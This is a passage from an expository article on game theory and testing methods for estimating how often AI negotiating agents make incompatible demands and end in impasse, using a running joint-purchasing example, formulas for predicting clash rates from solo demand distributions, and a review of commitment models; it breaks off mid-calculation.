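# Measuring the risk of incompatible demands between firm AI negotiators

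## What incompatible demands are and when they end in impasse

Two bargainers make incompatible demands when their claims together exceed what there is to divide. If neither gives way, the bargaining ends in impasse (no agreement), and both can lose a deal they would each have preferred to none. Economists have studied this problem in people since the 1950s, and it now arises with software too. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) lists negotiating contracts, procuring supplies and resolving disputes among the jobs people give to language models.

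Two companies that buy the same component could save 100 by ordering together, but their AI purchasing agents must agree on how to share the saving before the supplier's offer lapses. The larger buyer's agent claims 60, on the grounds that its company contributes more of the volume. The smaller buyer's agent claims 50, on the grounds that an equal split is fair. The claims add up to 110, which is more than the saving, so the offer lapses and both companies get nothing. Both claims had a decent argument behind them, but each agent lost more than it was holding out for. Accepting the other's claim would have given the smaller buyer 40 and the larger buyer 50, only 10 less than each agent demanded.

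### The demand game and its many equilibria

The standard model of this situation comes from the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, modelled negotiation as a non-cooperative game, one in which each player picks a strategy independently. Economists now call the core of that model the Nash demand game. Two players divide a sum of 1. At the same moment, player 1 demands a share x1 and player 2 demands a share x2. Each player also has a disagreement payoff, d1 or d2, which is what that player gets if they reach no agreement. The two disagreement payoffs add up to less than 1, so an agreement can leave both better off. The payoffs are:

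- if x1 + x2 ≤ 1, player 1 gets x1 and player 2 gets x2;
- if x1 + x2 > 1, player 1 gets d1 and player 2 gets d2.

The purchasing agents played x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.5, with both disagreement payoffs at zero.

To work out what rational players would do, game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of demands such that neither player can gain by changing only their own. Suppose the two demands use up the sum exactly and give each player at least the disagreement payoff. If player 1 asks for less, player 1 gets less. If player 1 asks for more, the demands exceed the sum and player 1 gets d1, which is no better than x1. The same is true for player 2. Every exact split from x1 = d1 to x1 = 1 − d2 is therefore an equilibrium. For the purchasing agents, these include 60–40, 50–50 and 99–1. In *Behavioural Economics*, a set of lecture slides on bargaining, Crawford (2013) concludes that the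 demand game is "no help in choosing" among the efficient agreements.

Some equilibria even waste part or all of the sum. If both players demand everything and would get nothing without a deal, neither can gain by asking for less, because the other's demand leaves nothing. In other equilibria, the players randomise. Suppose the larger buyer's agent asks for 60 one time in five and for 50 otherwise, while the smaller buyer's agent asks for 50 one time in six and for 40 otherwise. Asking for 60 then succeeds five times in six and brings the larger buyer's agent 50 on average, the same as it gets for certain by asking for 50. The smaller buyer's agent averages 40 either way. Neither can gain by changing its strategy, and they clash in one encounter out of thirty (1/5 × 1/6).

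Nash knew that the game had infinitely many equilibria. To select one, he proposed replacing the sharp limit with a blurred one, so that demands slightly above the sum still pay something and the payment tapers towards zero as the excess grows. He argued that only one equilibrium survives as the blur shrinks, and for two players who divide money and care only about its amount, it is the equal split. Duman and Trockel (2020), in the working paper *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, tried a blur that penalises one player's excess more heavily than the other's. They proved that for any efficient split in which both players get something, some blur of this kind leaves that split as the only surviving equilibrium. A 60–40 split survives if the taper is gentler on player 1 in the right proportion. They write that anyone who assumes symmetry has to justify it by something like equity or justice.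 The smaller buyer's agent therefore cannot justify its demand for 50 by mathematics alone, because the proof yields an equal split only if the two sides are treated alike, and whether to treat them alike is in dispute.

Other models of bargaining have a single answer. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, the players take turns making offers, and payoffs lose value with delay. If both players value a payoff one round later at a fraction δ of its worth today, the player who moves first gets a share of 1/(1 + δ), which approaches one half as δ approaches 1. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, gets a unique 50–50 split by assuming that toughness always carries some risk of breakdown. But these answers depend on added assumptions about the rules or the risks, and Crawford points out that real bargaining mostly lacks the clear-cut rules of a model like Rubinstein's. He also explains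 why a game as simple as Nash's can represent hours of offers and messages. If delay before the deadline barely reduces the payoffs, only the lowest share each negotiator will accept by the deadline matters. Those two shares then determine the outcome just as two demands would.

### Focal points and fairness norms

Payoffs alone don't determine what each side demands, but people often find another basis for choosing. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) posed the demand game to 40 people, with $100 to divide and no chance to talk, and 36 of them claimed $50. He called such an outcome a focal point, meaning one that stands out for reasons other than its payoff, so that each player expects the other to choose it.

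A second puzzle in the same informal survey is more instructive for the purchasing agents. Two people with incomes of $100 and $150 owe $25 in tax between them. Each writes down a share without talking to the other, and if the shares total less than $25, each pays the full $25. Schelling notes that this is logically the same game, since the two are in effect dividing a refund of $25. Yet seven of the ten people with the low income and five of the six with the high one chose to split the tax $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When Schelling added family sizes and spending habits to the question, most people went back to an even split. The samples are tiny, but a few words of context moved the focal point, and the record of who contributed how much to a joint order is the same kind of context. Two agents that both treat the record as relevant will settle on 60–40, and two that both ignore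 it will settle on 50–50. If only one treats it as relevant, their demands may be incompatible.

"Halves" and "in proportion to contribution" are fairness norms, rules that pick out one of several mutually beneficial splits as the right one. A player can follow one without caring about fairness. In an example from Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009), two selfish players can each claim an asset worth 99 or leave it, and each loses 1 if they fight. If both understand that the asset belongs to player 1, player 2 does best to leave it. Without any such understanding, each player claims it with probability 0.99 in the symmetric equilibrium, so they fight about 98 per cent of the time and each averages a payoff of zero. Myerson's players dispute the whole asset and risk very little by claiming it. The purchasing agents clash far less often in their randomised equilibrium,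 one time in thirty, because they disagree over only 10 of the 100 and each has a lot to lose by overclaiming.

Two reasonable companies can build agents that follow different norms. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) considers two companies that train negotiating systems separately and deploy them without coordinating. If the two sides are in identical positions, every impartial standard leads to the same outcome. If their positions differ, a standard that favours the greatest total gain can lead to one agreement and a standard that favours the worse-off party to another (economists write such standards as welfare functions). Neither system's training exposes the mismatch, because the two have never met. Even a shared norm may not be enough, since two agents that both believe in proportionality can still clash if one measures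 contribution by volume and the other by money paid up front.

Experiments with people suggest that rival norms prevent some agreements, even when the bargainers can talk. Crawford reviews a series by the economist Alvin Roth and collaborators in which pairs divided 100 lottery tickets, typically for a $20 prize for one player and a $5 prize for the other. The players could exchange messages and offers until a deadline. Between 8 and 33 per cent of bargains failed, depending on the conditions. Failures were most common when both players knew enough to apply more than one norm, such as equal tickets or equal expected money, or when it was not public who knew what.

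### From a clash to an impasse to a loss

The incompatibility rate is the share of encounters in which the two demands are incompatible, whether or not someone later gives way. The impasse rate is the share of encounters that end in impasse. In the one-shot demand game the two rates are equal, because neither player can change a demand after making it. Most negotiations do allow changes, which the economist Dutta models in two stages. First, both players announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, both players learn how much each of them would lose by backing down, and each then either sticks to the original demand or accepts the other's offer.

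An agent's firmness is the probability that it keeps its demand once it learns that the demands are incompatible. As long as compatible demands always lead to a deal,

impasse rate = incompatibility rate × probability that both sides then hold firm.

Suppose demands clash in 40 per cent of encounters and the two agents decide independently whether to hold firm. If each has a firmness of 0.9, both hold firm in 81 per cent of clashes, and the impasse rate is about 32 per cent. If each has a firmness of 0.5, the impasse rate is 10 per cent. One soft agent is enough to lower the rate, which is below 4 per cent when one agent has a firmness of 0.9 and the other 0.1.

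The independence assumption is doubtful if both agents run on the same model and tend to hold firm in the same cases. Two agents that each have a firmness of 0.5 might both hold firm in half of all clashes, or in none. In general, if the agents' firmness values are f1 and f2, the probability that both hold firm is at least f1 + f2 − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of f1 and f2. Measuring each agent's firmness separately therefore gives a fairly narrow range for the impasse rate when both are very firm or one is very soft, but a wide range in between.

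Firmness can come from a commitment, an act that makes retreating from a demand impossible or damaging. It can also come from focal points. Schelling observed that a negotiator who drops from 60 per cent to 50 can hold firm there, whereas one who drops to 49 looks likely to keep conceding. The larger buyer's agent therefore has an obvious place to stop if it concedes. The smaller buyer's agent has one at 40 only if it accepts that contribution counts, which it has been denying.

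The impasse rate is a poor guide to the value lost. An impasse destroys what an agreement would have added, 1 − d1 − d2. Suppose two pairs of agents each fail to agree in one encounter out of ten over a gain of 100. If the agents in the first pair have nothing to fall back on, they lose 10 per encounter on average, while agents in the second pair who can each get 45 elsewhere lose 1. If the fallbacks add up to more than the deal is worth, refusing it loses nothing, and the refusal is a warranted no-deal.

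Negotiators can also lose value without reaching an impasse. In the purchasing agents' randomised equilibrium, the two companies together average 90 out of 100. Clashes account for only about 3.3 of the missing 10. The rest is lost when the agents cautiously ask for 50 and 40, leaving 10 unclaimed.

### Why one agent's record cannot reveal a clash

Self-play is a match between two copies of one model, or between agents trained together. Cross-play is a match between different models, or between agents trained separately. Agents can reach agreement every time in self-play and never in cross-play. This could happen if one purchasing agent followed the rule "share by contribution", another followed the rule "share equally", and each could represent either company.

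| Larger buyer's agent | Smaller buyer's agent | Claims | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By contribution | By contribution | 60 + 40 | Exact fit |
| Equally | Equally | 50 + 50 | Exact fit |
| By contribution | Equally | 60 + 50 | Incompatible |
| Equally | By contribution | 50 + 40 | 10 left unclaimed |

Each agent always divides the 100 exactly in self-play, so a developer who tested either one against its own copy a thousand times would find no clash. When the two agents are paired with each other, they always fail to divide the 100 exactly, and whether they clash or leave money unclaimed depends on which company each one represents. Interviewing the agents separately would not help much to detect the problem, because giving the larger contributor 60 and splitting the money evenly are both reasonable answers.

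Still, not every agent would earn a good self-play record. An agent that adopts whichever norm favours its own side would demand 60 when representing the larger buyer and 50 when representing the smaller one, so its demands would be incompatible with its own copy's every time.

Average demands are also not enough to determine how often agents clash. Affonso ran 25 language models from seven developers through 38 games, including the Nash demand game, in both self-play and cross-play, and reports that average demands in cross-play cluster between 0.32 and 0.51 of the sum. Most pairs of averages in that range add up to less than 1, but the agents can still clash if their demands vary. An agent that always demands 0.45 never clashes with its copy, while an agent that demands 0.3 half the time and 0.6 the other half has the same average but clashes with its copy in a quarter of encounters, when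 both demand 0.6.

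## Predicting how often two agents clash from each one's demands alone

Average demands do not determine how often two agents clash, but the full distributions of their demands might. Suppose a tester asks each agent for a demand many times, with no live opponent, and counts how often it gives each answer. The result is the agent's solo demand distribution. The simplest prediction assumes that each agent demands in a live match what it demands alone, and that the two choose independently. If agent A demands x with probability p(x) and agent B demands y with probability q(y), the predicted incompatibility rate is

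P(x + y > 1) = Σ p(x) × q(y), summed over every pair of demands with x + y > 1.

Suppose A demands 0.5 with probability 0.7 and 0.6 with probability 0.3, while B demands 0.5 with probability 0.8 and 0.4 with probability 0.2. A and B clash only if A demands 0.6 and B demands 0.5, because every other pair of demands adds up to 1 or less. That happens in 24 per cent of encounters (0.3 × 0.8). Two copies of A avoid a clash only if both demand 0.5, which happens 49 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so they clash the other 51 per cent. Two copies of B never clash, because neither demands more than 0.5.

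Averaging two agents' self-play clash rates can badly mispredict how often they clash with each other in the demand game. The average is close to the actual rate for A against B, and *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports preliminary evidence of similar in-between results in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, when one stronger model joined a team of weaker ones. But the "by contribution" and "equally" purchasing agents never clashed in self-play and always clashed with each other when the first represented the larger buyer. The sum over pairs predicts that result correctly, as long as the tester records each agent's demands separately for each role.

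### Re-pairing recorded choices

Experimental economists have long done the same calculation with people. Mullin and Reiley (2006), in *Recombinant estimation for normal-form games, with applications to auctions and bargaining*, take the choices players made in their original groups and compute what would have happened if the players had been grouped differently. Bergstrom, Bergstrom and Garratt (2009), in *Ideal Bootstrapping and Exact Recombination*, explain that this works for a sealed-bid auction because bidders do not communicate before they bid, so each person would have bid the same in any other group. The same reasoning applies to a one-shot demand game if the players know nothing about their particular opponents.

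Researchers have used re-pairing on language models too. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) use recorded answers to compute the probability that two randomly drawn players chose the same option, which is their measure of coordination. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-oss models in a bargaining game by pairing the models' choices with choices students had made for an earlier study. Neither side could react to the other, so the payoffs are predictions of how a live match would go. These predictions could be wrong if students choose differently when they know the other player is a model.

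The question of whether to pair a recorded demand with itself arises only in self-play. With ten recorded demands from agent A, allowing such pairs lowers the expected estimate from 51 to about 49 per cent. Bergstrom and colleagues found in simulated auctions that allowing repeats biased estimates from small samples but still reduced their mean squared error, and that the difference vanished in large samples.

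### How the spread of demands changes the rate

If demands vary smoothly around an average, a tester needs only the averages μ1 and μ2 and the standard deviations σ1 and σ2. Assuming that the demands are independent and follow normal distributions, the incompatibility rate is

1 − Φ((1 − μ1 − μ2)/√(σ1² + σ2²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The numerator is the slack that the average demands leave within the sum, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the total demand.

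Suppose both agents demand 0.48 on average. If each has a standard deviation of 0.05, they clash about 29 per cent of the time. Raising both standard deviations to 0.10 lifts the rate to about 39 per cent. If both agents demand 0.52 on average, the same change lowers the rate from about 71 to 61 per cent.

The effect of spread reverses when the average demands add up to more than the sum available. At 0.48 each, they fit with 0.04 to spare, so a clash requires an unusually high total, and more spread makes high totals more common. At 0.52 each, they exceed the sum, so more spread leads to more deals by making low totals more common. In both cases, extra spread pulls the clash rate towards 50 per cent. If the averages add up to exactly 1, the rate is 50 per cent whatever the spread.

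Making an agent more consistent may therefore cause more clashes or fewer, depending on which agent it meets. Variation in just one agent's demands can also change the clash rate. If both agents demand 0.48 on average, but one has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the other 0.10, they clash about 36 per cent of the time, which is closer to the rate for two erratic agents than for two steady ones.

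### Demands bunched at one half

The normal formula fails badly when many demands fall on exactly one half. Two demands of 0.5 fit, but a smooth curve centred on a total of 1 puts half of its area above 1. For agents A and B, the approximation overstates every rate:

| Pairing | Average total demand | Exact rate | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against A | 1.06 | 51% | 82% |
| A against B | 1.01 | 24% | 57% |
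| B against B | 0.96 | 0% | 24% |

The exact sum over pairs remains accurate when demands are bunched, so a tester who has the individual demands should use it and keep the normal formula for seeing how the clash rate responds to averages and spread. But when demands are bunched, a small change in them can greatly alter even the exact prediction. Two copies of B never clash, but if one copy asked for 0.51 whenever it now asks for 0.5, they would clash 64 per cent of the time. A tester who rounds demands to the nearest 0.05, or who measures them over 100 tokens and then deploys the agent on a sum of $99.99, could miss a change of that size.

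### Adding firmness

When agents can still concede, the tester also needs the probability that both hold firm, and should estimate it using only the demands that clash. A and B clash only when A demands 0.6 and B demands 0.5, which happens in 24 per cent of negotiations. If A holds firm at 0.6 in 40 per cent of cases and B holds firm at 0.5 in 90 per cent, the impasse rate is 8.6 per cent (0.24 × 0.4 × 0.9). Suppose B holds firm at 0.4 in only 30 per cent of cases. If the tester averaged B's two rates to get 60 per cent, the predicted impasse rate would fall to 5.8 per cent, which is too low because B never clashes with A when it demands 0.4.

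In general, a tester should weight each clashing pair of demands separately:

impasse rate = Σ p(x) × q(y) × fA(x, y) × fB(y, x), summed over pairs with x + y > 1.

Here fA(x, y) is the probability that A keeps its demand of x after learning that B demanded y, and fB(y, x) is the corresponding probability for B. The formula treats the two agents' decisions to hold firm as independent once the demands are known.

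### When agents react to each other or to the same prompt

The prediction assumes that each agent behaves in a match as it did alone. Some agents ignore their opponents. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B always chose 0 in a number-guessing game, whatever its partner did. Other models respond to what they are told about their opponent. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), models played a game in which they contributed to a shared pot. For five or six of the nine prompt pairings tested, their contributions changed when the researchers told them that they were playing against themselves rather than "another AI agent". In the two-player version where the researchers asked for reasoning, the difference was at most four points.

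In a demand game, an agent's small reaction to its opponent's identity can greatly change how often the two clash. If two agents each demand 0.48 on average with a standard deviation of 0.05, and one raises its average to 0.52 when it learns who its opponent is, the predicted clash rate rises from 29 to 50 per cent.

Past moves can have a much larger effect. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four models play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. When the prompt asked only for an action, the three larger models cooperated in every round against their own copies, while the smallest, Llama-3-8B, defected almost every time. The larger models' cooperation collapsed when they met Llama-3-8B, whereas combining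 the self-play records would have predicted that they would keep cooperating while it exploited them. An agent that demands half in every self-play match could similarly start asking for more, or less, after a few rounds against a greedy opponent.

An agent's role can change its demand before anyone has moved. The "by contribution" agent demands 60 in one role and 40 in the other, so it never clashes with its own copy. A tester who pooled its demands from both roles would predict a clash in a quarter of encounters, when both copies draw 60. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also saw what looks like a role effect in the battle of the sexes, a game in which two players want to match but each prefers a different option. When the prompt asked only for an action, most models playing their own copies settled on player A's favourite in nearly every round. That option also came first in the prompt, so its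 position may have mattered more than the role.

Shared prompts can cause a different problem by correlating the two agents' demands. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) raises the possibility that users who delegate to the same model inherit the same strategic biases. A constant bias doesn't make the prediction wrong, because the solo distribution already includes it. For example, the 51 per cent for A against A reflects A's habit of overclaiming. The demands stop being independent when something that varies from match to match affects both agents. Aharon and colleagues found that GPT-oss-120B often ended a long chain of reasoning by picking the first option in a shuffled list. Its answers can therefore look random across many shuffles, while two copies that see the same list give the same answer.

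Suppose that agent A's demand depends entirely on how the prompt is worded, and that it demands 0.6 for three wordings out of ten. Two copies that always receive the same wording both demand 0.6 in 30 per cent of matches and 0.5 in the rest, so they clash 30 per cent of the time instead of 51. If the copies' demands tended to move in opposite directions, the rate could reach 60 per cent. The corresponding range for A against B is 10 to 30 per cent. A tester can avoid much of this error by calculating the rate separately for each wording and averaging the results, instead of pooling all the demands before pairing them.

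### Testing the prediction against live matches

A fair test has to record everything the prediction needs before the two agents meet:

1. Fix the complete agent, including its prompt, reasoning mode and tools. The underlying model's record is not enough. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, tested their method on 91 agents from a university hackathon that all used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or Flash-Lite but differed in their prompts, control logic and fallback rules.
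2. Collect demands in both roles, each in a fresh conversation. Vary the wording and the order of the options, and note which version produced which demand.
3. Ask the agent what it expects the other side to demand. Use separate conversations for this, because an agent that has just stated an expectation may change its own demand to fit.
4. Show the agent a clash between specific demands, and record whether it keeps its own demand or accepts the other side's offer. Repeat this for every combination that is likely to occur.
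5. Calculate the incompatibility rate and the impasse rate for each pairing, and write them down.
6. Run held-out cross-play, meaning live matches that played no part in the prediction, and compare the rates.

Agents' beliefs about their opponents help explain the errors. An agent that demands 0.6 because it expects its opponent to demand 0.4 will probably ask for less once it learns that the opponent likes equal splits. An agent that demands 0.6 while expecting its opponent to demand 0.5 is making a mistake if the game ends after these demands, but it may be bargaining deliberately if it expects the opponent to concede.

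The tester should begin with a single round between anonymous opponents, using the same prompts as in the solo measurements. Neither agent then has any information to react to, so the predicted clash rate should match the observed rate, apart from sampling error. If it doesn't, the fault is probably in the test itself, such as a changed temperature setting (which controls how random a model's answers are). Next, the tester can name the opponent while keeping everything else the same. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) describes this kind of comparison for a number-guessing game, with prompts that differed only in whether the opponents were humans or other AI models. Later matches can give both agents the same background document, or let them play repeatedly and see each other's moves. Because each change adds one possible cause of failure, the tester can see which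 one makes the predicted and observed rates diverge.

The prediction should also be compared with simple baselines. One assigns every pairing the average clash rate. If it predicts just as well, measuring each agent's demands alone has added nothing. Another baseline predicts that two agents will clash at the midpoint of their self-play clash rates.

### How many matches a test needs

With 100 recorded demands from each agent, a tester can form 10,000 pairs, but each demand appears in 100 of them, so the pairs are far from independent. For A against B, the standard error of the predicted 24 per cent is about 3.9 percentage points, compared with about 4.3 points from watching 100 live matches. Re-pairing therefore improves precision by about as much as watching 23 extra matches would. In an earlier working-paper version of their article, Mullin and Reiley calculated larger gains for an auction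 and an ultimatum game (in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts or rejects it), equivalent to enlarging the sample by 40 to 200 per cent.

Abrevaya (2006), in *On recombinant estimation for experimental data*, showed that the re-pairing estimator is a U-statistic, so it has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimator and a simple standard error for large samples. To get the standard error in the demand game, the tester finds the share of B's demands that each of A's demands would clash with, then divides the variance of those shares by the number of A's demands. The tester does the same for B, adds the two results and takes the square root. Abrevaya recommends this kind of formula over Mullin and Reiley's standard error, which was too small in simulations.

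The solo approach saves the most work when there are many agents to test. Sixteen agents can form 136 pairings, counting self-play, so running 100 matches per pairing would take 13,600 matches. The solo approach needs only 1,600 demands for each role. The tester still needs live matches to check the prediction, but can run them for just a sample of the pairings.

There must be enough of those matches to reveal an error in the prediction. If the prediction for A against B uses 100 demands from each agent and the observed rate comes from 100 matches, the difference between the two rates has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 11 points either way. A true clash rate of 34 per cent instead of the predicted 24 could easily go unnoticed. Four times as many demands and matches would cut the margin to under 6 points.

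Repeated rounds of a game provide less information than the same number of separate matches, because the agents remember earlier rounds. If the outcomes of any two rounds in a game have a correlation of 0.5, ten rounds carry as much information about the average clash rate as 1.8 separate matches. The safest course is to treat the whole game as one observation, or to use only its opening round when testing a prediction about one-shot demands. Pairings that share an agent are not independent either, since one model that makes high demands can raise the clash rate in all of its matches. Potter and colleagues allowed for this with a mixed-effects regression, which gives each model its own effect on the outcome and so separates a model's general behavior from effects specific to a pair.

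### Existing evidence on the prediction

No published study appears to have predicted incompatibility rates from language models' solo demands and then checked the predictions against live matches. Bergstrom and colleagues compared re-pairing with known true values, but their simulated bidders could not react to anyone, so that comparison tests only the statistics.

In the nearest experiment, Potter and colleagues ran 276 pairings of 23 open-weight models through five rounds of the demand game with one dollar at stake. After each round, both models saw the other's demand and reasoning. Pairs whose internal activations on the same texts were more similar earned more together. The researchers checked whether similar demands explained this and found no significant effect of the gap between the two demands (p = 0.281). But the gap doesn't determine whether demands fit. Two demands of 60 cents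 have no gap and clash, while demands of 60 and 40 cents have a gap of 20 cents and fit exactly, so the result leaves open whether each model's demands alone could have predicted the clashes.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) scored two copies of a model as if they chose independently. They told each copy that it faced the same model, asked it for a probability distribution over its options, and calculated the expected joint payoff from the two distributions. Asking for a distribution takes fewer queries than sampling a hundred demands, but a tester would have to check that the agent chooses with the probabilities it states.

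Shapira and colleagues trained a predictor on games between 13 language models. They then gave it up to 16 earlier games by an agent that was not in the training data, and used it to predict that agent's next offer or whether the agent would accept the current one. Adding the internal activations of a small language model that read the dialogue reduced the error in predicted bargaining offers by 14 per cent. Predicting acceptances is close to measuring firmness, but the method predicts single decisions in games of alternating offers, not how often two agents will clash.

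Data for a partial test may already exist. Affonso has published round-by-round records of the demand game for 16 models, mostly cheaper ones, with each model playing itself and every other model. The game's metrics are the average demand and its standard deviation, but in a ten-round game with full history, the standard deviation mixes random variation with reactions to the opponent, so it is a poor input for the normal formula. Opening demands avoid that problem, and with five trials per pairing there should be at least 80 from each model. A researcher could use them to predict clashes in later rounds and see how quickly the predictions go wrong as the models react to each other. Five trials are too few to judge any single pairing, since a pair with a true opening clash rate of 24 per cent would show no opening clashes about a quarter of the time.

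## Theory of commitment: how firmness and uncertainty set the chance of impasse

Pairing two agents' recorded demands, as if they chose independently, estimates how often they will clash but doesn't explain why either agent would make a demand that might fail. Bargaining theory offers two main reasons. An agent that is unsure what the other side will demand may gain on average by accepting some risk of impasse, and an agent that can hold firm may overclaim because it expects the other side to give way. The models below assume each side knows what a deal is worth to the other, so hidden valuations don't cause the failures in these models.

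### The best demand against an unknown opponent

Suppose an agent makes a single demand x and gets nothing without a deal. Let F(y) be the probability, as the agent sees it, that the other side demands y or less. The agent's demand fits if the other side demands no more than 1 − x, so the agent should choose x to maximise

x · F(1 − x).

The table works this out for three beliefs centred on an equal split. Each treats every demand in its range as equally likely.

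| The other side's demand lies in | Best demand | Risk of a clash | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.40 | 0% | 0.40 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.35 | 12.5% | 0.31 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |

With the middle belief, a demand x between 0.3 and 0.7 succeeds with probability (0.7 − x)/0.4, so the expected payoff is x(0.7 − x)/0.4, which is highest at x = 0.35. With the narrowest belief, the same method puts the peak at 0.30. But any demand up to 0.40 is certain to succeed, so asking for less than 0.40 lowers the payoff without making success more likely.

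As the range widens around one half, the agent keeps making the highest safe demand, which falls until the range runs from one third to two thirds. Beyond that point, the agent starts to take risks and its demand rises again. Severe uncertainty therefore makes the agent bolder than mild uncertainty does, because lowering its demand no longer reduces the risk by much. A higher disagreement payoff also makes it bolder. With a payoff of 0.2, an agent with the middle belief should demand 0.45 and accept a 37.5 per cent risk of impasse.

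The risk that an agent accepts may be very different from the risk it faces. If two agents both hold the middle belief, each demands 0.35, so they never clash but leave 0.30 unclaimed. Rasmusen similarly criticizes a 1979 model by Alvin Roth, in which each player makes the best demand given a belief about the other, but the two beliefs are inconsistent. Optimistic agents make the opposite error. An agent that expects the other to demand between 0.2 and 0.4 will demand 0.60 and see no risk, but two such agents will clash every time.

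Correct beliefs don't always prevent clashes. Rasmusen notes that the demand game has equilibria in which both players spread their demands between 0.3 and 0.7. In one of these, each player demands exactly 0.3 three times in seven and more than that otherwise, and the probability of demanding y or less is F(y) = 0.3/(1 − y). Every demand in the range then earns 0.3 on average, so neither player has a reason to change. They clash in about a quarter of encounters, even though each knows how often the other makes each demand.

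### Nash's smoothing and the cost of asking for more

Nash's blurred limit, which he used to select one equilibrium, works through the same trade-off. Let g(s) be the probability that a total demand of s fits. Player 1 maximises x1 · g(x1 + x2), and at the best demand a small increase neither helps nor hurts:

g(s) + x1 · g′(s) = 0, so x1 = −g(s)/g′(s).

Player 2's condition has the same right-hand side, so the two demands must be equal. If they were unequal, the player with the larger share would have more to lose from a slightly greater chance of failure and would want to ask for less.

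The amount of uncertainty also determines how often the players fail to agree. Suppose the two purchasing agents know only that the saving from their joint order is normally distributed around 100. If the standard deviation is 10, each agent demands about 44 and their demands are incompatible 12 per cent of the time. If it is 5, they each demand 46 and fail 5 per cent of the time. If it is 1, they each demand almost 49 and fail in fewer than 1 per cent of cases.

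The same equations apply if the agents know the sum but are unsure about each other. Suppose each agent's belief is a normal curve centred on what the other really demands. If both curves have a standard deviation of 5, both agents demand 46. Each thinks it is running a 5 per cent risk of impasse, but the two demands are always compatible. If one agent's belief has a standard deviation of 5 and the other's has 10, the better-informed agent demands about 60 and the other about 31. An agent that forecasts its opponent more precisely can therefore take a larger share without being more stubborn.

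Uncertainty selects the equal split only if asking for slightly more always carries some risk. If the saving is always between 95 and 105, with every amount equally likely, the agents can divide 95 in any way that gives each at least 10. None of these splits can fail, and neither side gains by asking for more. Slight uncertainty about the saving is therefore not enough to predict a 50–50 split, because the outcome also depends on the probability distribution.

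### Commitment as a way to win

In his 1956 essay on bargaining, Schelling argued that an inability to retreat can be an advantage. Suppose the larger buyer's agent cannot accept less than 60, and the smaller buyer's agent knows it. The smaller buyer's agent must choose between 40 and nothing, so it takes 40. The argument doesn't depend on whether 60 is fair.

Negotiators can commit themselves to a position in many ways. Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, quote Schelling's example of union officials who persuade their members that management can afford $2. Officials who then settled for less might lose their jobs, so management has reason to believe they will insist on $2. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, add the example of delegates whose visible mandates allow them to agree only to certain terms.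 They also point out that events can provide an excuse to back down, for example if a country has based its position in climate talks on emissions figures that turn out to be wrong.

The tactic fails if both sides use it. Two agents that cannot accept less than 60 have no deal available, however clearly each explains its position. Each side may still want to try, since it cannot be sure that the other will succeed in committing itself.

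### Crawford's model and the effect of harder commitment

Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, formally modeled this contest, and Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, credits that model as the first. As in Dutta's two-stage model, bargainers whose demands clash can still stick or concede, but in Crawford's each learns only its own loss from backing down. In the version Crawford could solve, that loss is either zero or too large for backing down to be worthwhile.

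Let q be the probability of the high cost. Dutta's earlier draft (2011) of *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* summarizes Crawford's result as showing that equilibria without impasse typically exist if q is high, but that every equilibrium carries some risk of impasse if q is low enough. An agent that expects its opponent to be free to concede has little to lose by asking for more, so agents that can rarely commit may still reach an impasse, even though they should seemingly find it easy to compromise.

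For example, suppose both purchasing agents plan to ask for 50, and the larger buyer's agent considers asking for 60 instead. In Dutta's close variant of the model, if both concede, they meet halfway between their demands, with 55 for the larger buyer and 45 for the other. The table gives the larger buyer's share in each case when q is 0.2.

| Larger buyer's agent | Smaller buyer's agent | Probability | Larger buyer gets |
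|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | Stuck | 4% | 0 |
| Stuck | Free | 16% | 60 |
| Free | Stuck | 16% | 50 |
| Free | Free | 64% | 55 |

Asking for 60 brings the larger buyer 52.8 on average, compared with a certain 50, but carries a 4 per cent chance of impasse. If q is 0.6, both agents are stuck 36 per cent of the time and asking for 60 brings only 35.2 on average, so the risk of impasse keeps both at 50.

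In this variant, Dutta proves that every equilibrium involves some impasse if q is below one half. Impasse can also occur when q is high, because for any q strictly between 0 and 1 there is an equilibrium in which both sides demand (1 + q)/2 and reach impasse with probability q². At q = 0.9, both demand 95 per cent of the sum and lose it 81 per cent of the time. Dutta notes that Gori and Villanacci have since shown that impasse can persist at high q in Crawford's original model too.

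Harder commitment therefore makes it possible for both sides to avoid overclaiming, but makes overclaiming more destructive if they still do it. A tester can't predict from q alone whether they will overclaim.

### When both sides try to claim everything

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, reach a starker prediction. The core of their argument can be shown with a game in which each side either waits or pays a cost c to try to commit to demanding the whole sum. An attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the other side's. A side that isn't committed accepts whatever a committed opponent leaves it, and if neither side is committed, they split the sum evenly.

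If both attempt, each side gets everything with probability q(1 − q), when its own attempt succeeds and the other's fails. It gets half with probability (1 − q)², when both fail. Before costs, that adds up to

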